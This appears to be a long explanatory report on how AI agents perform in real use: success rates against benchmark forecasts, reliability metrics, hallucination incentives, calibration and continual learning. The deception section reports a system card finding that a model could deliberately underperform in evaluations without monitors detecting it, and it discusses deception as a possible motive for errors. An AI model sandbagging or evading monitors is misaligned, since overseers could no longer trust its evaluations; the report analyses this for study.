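Field tests cover a few hundred tasks at most, but AI companies can examine their own employees' daily use of agents. OpenAI and Google published some of those data in the autumn of 2026. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that these data discredit the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

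Part of that gap comes from which people the AI is compared with. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, messiness and everything else would account for only a factor of three or four. The benchmark figures are also uncertain. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models directly, so Naam's comparison uses a rule of thumb to convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons.

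OpenAI's figures support Naam's main point. In its first report, from September 2026, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify sessions by how long the task would have taken a person and whether it succeeded. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings can both be true because a system that can complete some tasks of that length may still fail at most of them.

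OpenAI's November update estimates how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were doing better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had done in March on tasks half as long. Despite this fast progress, Naam says the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. This may be because of the success rate Naam chose. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, which is 2.6 times as long. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

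The curve is drawn from only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. Still, the calculation shows how both impressions could be right, since agents may be learning to complete many longer tasks while still failing at certain kinds of short ones. Someone who can check the work and try again will notice the improvement, but an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised will care more about the remaining failures.

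Success rates from everyday use also depend on which tasks employees choose to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a quarter of its work to three-quarters, its overall success rate falls from 60% to 40%, even though the agent hasn't changed. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as models improved. Its September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, so the figures probably understate the improvement. They could also overstate what agents can do today, because people don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to get wrong. High-level planning, for instance, was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents did. Epoch's test avoids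 this problem by giving every model the same tasks, though it covers far fewer tasks.

Another reply to Naam is that scaffolds lag behind models, so some failures reflect missing tools or permissions. The second phase of Project Vend and the new scaffold for the Remote Labor Index make this plausible. It explains OpenAI's results less convincingly, because few organisations are better placed than OpenAI to build good tools for its agents, and Naam's adjustment already allows for some tool errors.

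Agents may still contribute substantially even if their horizon at 80% is short. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a November 2026 METR investigation, which concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval about 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Naam notes that Anthropic had METR redact some of the most compelling evidence, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to increased spending and other inputs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated some components of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the process from end to end.

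Researchers can get a lot of work done with unreliable agents by running many of them. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once, and the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. An agent that fails at one 15-minute job in five can still save time if the researcher can spot the failure in a minute or two, but not if finding the mistake takes as long as doing the job.

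## How often is AI wrong, and does it know when it is?

A researcher supervising four agents needs to know which of their results to check. Accuracy, the share of runs an agent gets right, doesn't help much, because an agent that fails at random can have the same accuracy as one that always fails at the same tasks.

Agents with the same average pass rate can differ in how often they succeed repeatedly. Suppose a company runs every task eight times and counts a task only if all eight runs pass. If each run has an independent 90% chance of passing, the agent passes all eight runs on 0.9^8 of the tasks, or about 43%. If it always passes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, it passes all eight runs on 90%. An agent that always passes 80% of tasks and passes the others half the time also averages 90%, but it passes all eight runs on just over 80%.

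An agent that fails at random on 10% of runs would have to cut its failure rate to 1.3% to succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI customer service agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. Customers with identical claims would get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and lead to lawsuits. An accuracy score of 60% doesn't show this inconsistency, because an agent that handled the same 60% of requests correctly every time would also score 60%.

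### What reliability consists of

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found the same four concerns in each field. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Passing or failing; the types of action it takes; their order; the time and money it uses |
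| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Three measures of how well its stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How much damage do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

If an agent passes a task on a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². This score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. An agent that passes four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that passes three out of five scores 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. Over many runs, the agent that fails at random 10% of the time would score about 0.64, and the one that always fails the same tasks would score 1.

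Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its usual accuracy, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that does the worst possible damage on 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, which looks excellent. They therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, and recommend treating it as a separate requirement.

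### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with 20% probability.

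Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA. One possible reason is that τ-bench's simulated airline allows only a limited set of actions, whereas a GAIA agent browsing the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

The dimensions also improved unevenly. Most models recovered well from tool failures, and the newest ones broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But on GAIA, several models became much less accurate when the same request was reworded, perhaps because a slightly different reading leads the agent to run a different web search, and the misunderstanding grows from there.

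Outcome consistency was low for every model, even though the researchers had set the temperature (which controls how randomly the software picks each word) to zero wherever they could. Small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word, and one different word can change everything after it. Agents usually chose similar types of action on each run but took them in a different order. Many users run models at a higher temperature, so their results may vary even more.

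*Agent*, Princeton HAL's online results page for GPT-5.5, lists robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on two benchmarks. The model's consistency was 0.61 on the benchmark where it was 62.8% accurate and 0.84 on the one where it was 79.5% accurate.

These scores depend on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues intended. An agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1, while a more useful successor with a 60% chance of passing each task scores about 0.04. Part of the flat trend may therefore come from newer models sometimes passing tasks that earlier ones always failed. The study has some evidence of this effect, since smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But the effect can't explain the whole trend, because further gains in accuracy should raise consistency once a model passes most tasks, and even the best models in the study were still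 erratic.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. Until agents are that accurate, unreliability matters most where nobody reviews their work before it takes effect, unless the agents can recognise doubtful cases and pass them on.

### Why models make things up

For their 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that hallucinations like these begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and persist because of how developers test and train models afterwards.

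A model can learn spelling from the patterns in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably give someone's birthday only if the text contained it. To estimate how many birthdays the text will be missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a sample has 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of further mentions would concern people who weren't in the sample. A model that has learned to give birthdays as often as its training text does will sometimes give them for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

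The paper turns this into a lower limit on a model's error rate. For facts without any pattern, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million examples, the second and third terms come to about 2 percentage points, so if s is 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

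Ordinary training tends to make δ small, because if raising or lowering a whole group of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, training will usually make that change. The odd result is that a model is bound to invent some facts *because* it matches the statistics of its training text so well.

A model can give a false answer even when it has all the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly. More reasoning helps with this kind of error, but it can't supply missing facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

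The theory depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, classified statements only by whether they could occur in the source of the training documents, regardless of whether they were true. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues instead divide statements into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so they expect real error rates to be higher.

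They also argue that hallucinations are avoidable, contrary to a common claim. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be far less useful than a language model. The limit applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, and developers can train a model further so that it declines to answer when it lacks the facts.

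### When is it worth answering?

Developers train models further, but their measures of success often discourage admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four right, and scores 64 despite giving 36 false answers. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check creates the same incentive to guess, since a lucky guess earns a reward and "I don't know" never does.

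Charging for mistakes changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose k points, and "I don't know" score 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores zero, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right, p, is greater than k/(1 + k). Without a penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. To set a threshold t, the test designer chooses a penalty of t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the model that guesses would score 28 and the one that abstains when unsure would still score 60.

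Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. They also want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, because an extra test for hallucinations won't change much if developers still compete on dozens of tests that reward guessing. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but the paper doesn't include an experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and retrained a model. Penalties also help only if the model can distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Otherwise it will give fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

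Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, has a penalty of this kind. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. In the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest percentage of correct answers, 68%.

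The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Readers can use the published figures to estimate how Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ, and how each would score under other penalties if it gave the same answers.

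| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | About 5% | About 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | About 18 | About −130 |

Fable 5.1 ranks above Carbon if wrong answers aren't penalized, because it answers more questions correctly. But when it couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, so even a moderate penalty puts Carbon ahead. Someone who can check each answer quickly might still prefer Fable 5.1.

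A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Its 4% hallucination rate is good evidence that it seldom guesses when it doesn't have the answer, but not that it can answer many questions correctly.

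The models probably haven't memorised the test, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, so scores are mostly lower than on the previous version, but this doesn't show that models got worse. Its version of a legal benchmark is stricter and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

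### How to measure whether a model knows its limits

A model that declines to answer gives a crude signal of doubt. A stated probability, such as "80% sure", is more informative. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its "80% sure" answers are correct.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the model's answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

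ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number. The Brier score instead looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the stated confidence and y_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It is 90% confident about five of them and passes four. It is 60% confident about the other five and passes two. The gaps between confidence and pass rate are 10 and 20 percentage points, which average to an ECE of 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared errors sum to 4 × 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.85 for the first five tasks and 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40 for the other five. Dividing the total, 2.25, by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225.

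The table compares this agent with two others that have the same passes and failures but state different confidence levels. It also shows discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish successes from failures.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
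|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five tasks, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The agent that is 60% confident about everything has perfect calibration because it passes 60% of the tasks, but its confidence scores don't show which four results are wrong. The overconfident agent in the top row is more useful despite its worse ECE, since a user who checked only the five tasks it was least confident about would find three of the four failures.

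Researchers can also use the Brier score to compare AI forecasters with human ones. This matters for the work AISI had in mind, much of which involves calculated risks and predictions. The comparison is fair only if both forecast the same events, because some events are easier to score well on. Someone who always gives a probability of 50% will score 0.25, but on events that happen 5% of the time, someone who always gives 5% will get a better score of about 0.05, knowing nothing else about them. An AI system also has an unfair advantage if its training text includes the outcome, so the forecasts need to be about events that haven't happened yet.

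### Are models getting better at it?

Older models were badly overconfident. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models mostly gave confidence levels between 80% and 100%, however accurate they were. It also cites calibration errors above 70% for the first models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions. Those models got few of the questions right, so stating high confidence was bound to produce a large calibration error. Margondai and colleagues conclude that human experts know the limits of their competence in a way that current models don't, but this evidence is from 2024 and 2025.

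Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task, and found that newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Claude models did best, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, every agent was still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed some improvement.

Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence on τ-bench came from flaws in the test. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. If an agent confidently solves one of these tasks but is marked wrong, it looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 26 tasks, on which the agents' calibration looked better.

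Models got better at estimating how often they fail, but improved less at discrimination, the ability to tell which of their answers are wrong. On GAIA, most models showed modest discrimination, but newer models were no better than older ones, and some were worse. On τ-bench, discrimination improved from a very low starting point, but most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

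GPT-5.5's results suggest the same. Princeton HAL lists its predictability (1 minus the Brier score) as 0.84 on the benchmark where its accuracy was 79.5%. It would also have scored 0.84 if it had stated 79.5% confidence on every task. On the other benchmark, it scored 0.80 and would have scored 0.77 if it had always stated its average accuracy there. By this measure, its stated confidence was hardly more useful than its average accuracy.

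Researchers may be able to measure a model's confidence better by looking at its internal probabilities, or by training a separate system to predict its failures from a record of its actions. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent directly because companies generally don't give customers access to a model's internals. Their results are a fair guide to what an ordinary user can find out, but a developer may be able to find out more.

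### Does a confident error show a lack of ability?

AISI suggested that a confident error may come from training incentives or deception, and some evidence supports the role of training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. The later training seems to have damaged an ability the model already had, or at least made it harder to see. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the better calibration of recent models suggests that later training doesn't have to do this.

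An evaluator can test the effect of incentives by asking a model the same questions under different penalties for wrong answers. If the model answers nearly everything when there is no penalty, but with a 9-point penalty declines mostly the questions it would have got wrong, it could already distinguish its likely errors from its correct answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. If the model keeps giving the same false answers, it probably can't make that distinction, although it may also have failed to follow the instruction about penalties.

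Deception is harder to test for, because a deceptive model might also behave well in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. A wrong answer from such a model doesn't prove that it couldn't have given the right one. But OpenAI was pushing the model to evade the monitors, so this shows what it can do under pressure, not what it does on its own. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

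When a model simply gets someone's birthday wrong, deception seems the least likely of these explanations, because the model gains nothing by it and the statistics of training and the tendency to guess already predict the error. Deception is a more serious possibility when a model could benefit from it, for example when an evaluator's verdict determines whether the company will restrict the model.

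### Is there a mathematical limit?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that a system can't be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, as they define these terms. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

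The proof adapts work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing from the 1930s. The simplest version uses a program that queries the AI system about whether the program itself will eventually stop. The program runs forever if the system outputs "yes" and stops at once if it outputs any other answer. An accurate system can't output "yes", because that would make its answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can prove this, but the system can never give that answer.

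Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for calibrated systems, which may answer at random, so the problem does not come only from demanding perfection. If such a system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and a similar rule applies to "does not halt". For any such system that always finishes its own computation, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, yet the system always declines to answer when given it. The proof again relies on a program that consults the system about itself, but this one must estimate how likely the system is to give a certain answer.

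This requirement is much stricter than the usual standard of good calibration. The ECE averages over many answers, so a model can score well while being overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Panigrahy and Sharan require the probability to be roughly right for every program on which the system ever gives an answer. Their p is also how often the system gives the answer, rather than a confidence it states. A model could have an ECE near zero on every existing benchmark without meeting their definition.

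The theorem therefore doesn't explain why today's models hallucinate or misjudge their confidence, because those models make false claims and so aren't accurate in the paper's sense. It also doesn't establish how often a system would have to decline ordinary questions. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, since the proof concerns specially constructed cases. Developers could train a new version to solve the program that the old one couldn't, but someone could then write another program that the new version couldn't solve.

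The theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines in general, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that. People can solve the problem because the program consults the AI system rather than them. If a program waited for a particular person's prediction and then did the opposite, that person couldn't predict it correctly either.

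## Can AI systems learn on the job?

A user can correct an agent's confident mistake, but the correction helps later only if the agent retains it. An employee who hears once that a client hates pie charts will usually remember. A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so an agent will avoid pie charts next time only if its scaffold saves the remark and includes it in the model's later input.

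The adaptability category on AISI's map covers both taking in a job's context and continual learning, which means improving with experience without losing earlier skills. For example, a temp who studies every document on the first morning but works no better in the sixth month has taken in the context without learning continually.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, covers the ways an AI system can learn with one formula:

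(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is everything the scaffold stores outside them, such as notes and old conversations, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. In ordinary commercial agents, only s changes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that memory features are already widely used, while changing a model's parameters after release is still a research topic.

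Under this definition, an agent that keeps better notes is learning continually. Other writers use "continual learning" only for changes to the model's parameters, so people can disagree about whether a system learns even when they agree about what it does.

### What each method keeps

The simplest method is to keep everything in the context window. A model can follow corrections and imitate examples in the window, which researchers call in-context learning, and nothing is lost until the window is full. According to Transformer's January 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn*, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (two million is about 25 novels).

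That is close to the amount of language a new employee hears and reads in the first months. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour this way. Over six months of eight-hour days, that is about two million words, slightly more than the largest of those windows can hold. A record of those words would still leave out whatever the employee saw or practised without words. A long window also takes a lot of memory and computation, because a standard model stores intermediate results for every token in it and uses them to produce each new word. And as Willette and colleagues found with repetitive documents, a model doesn't necessarily make careful use of text that fits in its window.

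When the context window fills up, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, which keeps the main decisions but can lose the reasons for them. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement he and the agent had worked out together because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

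A scaffold can also save notes in a database, search them when a new request arrives, and add the relevant ones to the context window. This method, called retrieval, has almost unlimited room for notes, and a person can read them and delete the wrong ones. But the model receives only the notes that the search finds. For example, a note that a client rejected the last forecast for ignoring sales tax doesn't help if the search misses it when the client requests a new one. Notes also can't hold a skill that nobody has put into words.

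Fine-tuning, or further training on examples from the job, changes the model's parameters. A version called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computation because it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If one layer of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA might add the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. The developer then trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. According to the publication Transformer, LoRA is good for small adjustments but can't handle larger changes of skill. Somebody also has to collect the examples and run the training, so the model learns in batches.

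The most ambitious option is to update parameters while the system is working. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger model. The module changes its parameters whenever it receives surprising input. This avoids the need for a context window that keeps growing, but only the module learns, because the larger model stays frozen.

### Why new learning can erase old learning

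Developers keep the main model frozen partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network suddenly loses old abilities when it trains on something new. This happens because the network uses the same parameters for many things. Researchers described the effect in 1989.

Training a network on something new can undo part of what it learned earlier, even if the network has only two parameters. Suppose its output is a·x + b·y, and both parameters start at zero. Training it to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1) raises both parameters equally, to a = 1 and b = 1. Training it next to output 0 for (1, 0) lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 1, because only a affects that output. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but its output for (1, 1) has dropped from 2 to 1.

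Setting a = 0 and b = 2 satisfies both lessons, and the network would have found those values if it had trained on the two together. Developers therefore mix old examples with new ones, which works but means repeating old material each time. They can also penalise changes to parameters that matter for earlier skills, or add new parameters for new skills, as LoRA does. The brain may avoid the problem because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

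Freezing a model avoids problems other than forgetting. Transformer points out that if every piece of user feedback changed the parameters, malicious users could teach a model to be racist. A company would also have to stop a shared model from repeating to one customer what it had learned from another.

As an example of a technique to watch, AISI cites *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model might list its implications. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on this list using LoRA, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to better answers.

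A model with seven billion parameters answered 33.5% of questions about a passage correctly after training directly on it, hardly more than before. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it answered 47% correctly by training on material it had written itself. That was slightly better than with material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. So a model can learn to write useful training material for itself. But when it trained on one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The method also needs test questions with known answers to calculate the reward, and most jobs don't provide those.

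Opinions differ on how hard the remaining problem is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* still described Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as relying on predefined procedures for saving memories and skills, although the agent can choose what to keep within those procedures. They are useful, but fall well short of a model that learns from its work as a person does.

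### Do agents get better with practice?

LoCoMo, one of AISI's two benchmarks for the use of context, includes answering questions about long conversations and summarizing events in them. The other, LongMemEval, has questions that require combining several conversations, noticing that a fact has changed, or declining to answer when the conversations don't contain enough information. High scores on either would show that a system can find and use what someone told it, but not that it does its fifth sales forecast better than its first.

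To measure that, researchers need to compare the same system with and without its past experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each area has a hidden pattern that a system can discover only through experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shopping database. The column names are obscure, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

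The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each system achieved:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with its history, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with the same method, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better learner.

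Special memory software mostly didn't help. Sonnet's gain fell to 18.2% when it had to rely on a notepad it maintained itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its plain history and 8.6% with ACE, a system that builds a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. Another memory product, Mem0, matched the plain history. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback, and that stored memories could preserve outdated beliefs.

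Plain history may have had an advantage because each sequence had only tens of problems. After a year at work, much of the history would no longer fit in the context window, and an agent would need to select from it. The study's results show that current memory tools are weak, but they don't show whether parameter updates would do better, because the study didn't test any method that changes the model's parameters.

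*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on machine-learning research, such as building a program to forecast traffic or electricity use. Each agent worked through series of three to five related tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, while another started each task afresh. The researchers scored both from 0 to 100.

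Agents with prior experience led by 24 points on average a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline, when just two of the five were still ahead. Much of the early lead came from having a working solution sooner. Agents scored zero until they produced one, and experience shortened that wait by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. After adjusting for when each agent produced its first solution and how good that solution was, Qin and colleagues found no remaining advantage from experience for any of the five agents.

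| Agent | Final score when starting afresh | Change in final score with experience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 |

Qin and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once. When they repeated the one for GPT-5.6-Sol, the change in final score varied by up to 0.75 points, so the differences of less than a point are probably noise. Sonnet 4.6 clearly benefited, perhaps because it had the most room to improve. Saving nine minutes out of 30 is valuable to an employer who pays by the hour, but it's the sort of benefit that comes from reusing earlier code. A person who had spent years on such problems should also reach better answers.

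A further experiment separated the effect of written lessons from that of leftover code. Before each task, a fresh agent received notes from earlier tasks in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. For three of the four models tested, the relevant notes led to better first solutions than the unrelated ones but slowed the search for good solutions overall. They didn't reliably improve the final result for any model. In some runs, a very specific note led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

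*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on tasks closer to office work. Professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, with each series set in one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one series, a chip engineer first lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor design, and later has to adapt those fixes, test them and explain the faults to customers. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even though it received feedback after a failure and could resubmit once.

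Those figures count every assignment the agent never reached as a failure, which makes it look as though the agent did worse as a job went on. Counting only the assignments it reached, Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments, 66% of second, 69% of third, 85% of fourth and 70% of fifth. The pass rate neither falls steadily nor clearly improves. Later assignments have longer checklists, which could lower the rate, but the series in which the agent got that far may be easier, which could raise it. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that measuring what agents carry over between series would require a separate run in which they start each series afresh.

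The scaffold made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments with the Hermes-Agent scaffold and 17% with OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may have done better because it has better memory, or just because it has better tools.

### Is this what keeps AI from replacing workers?

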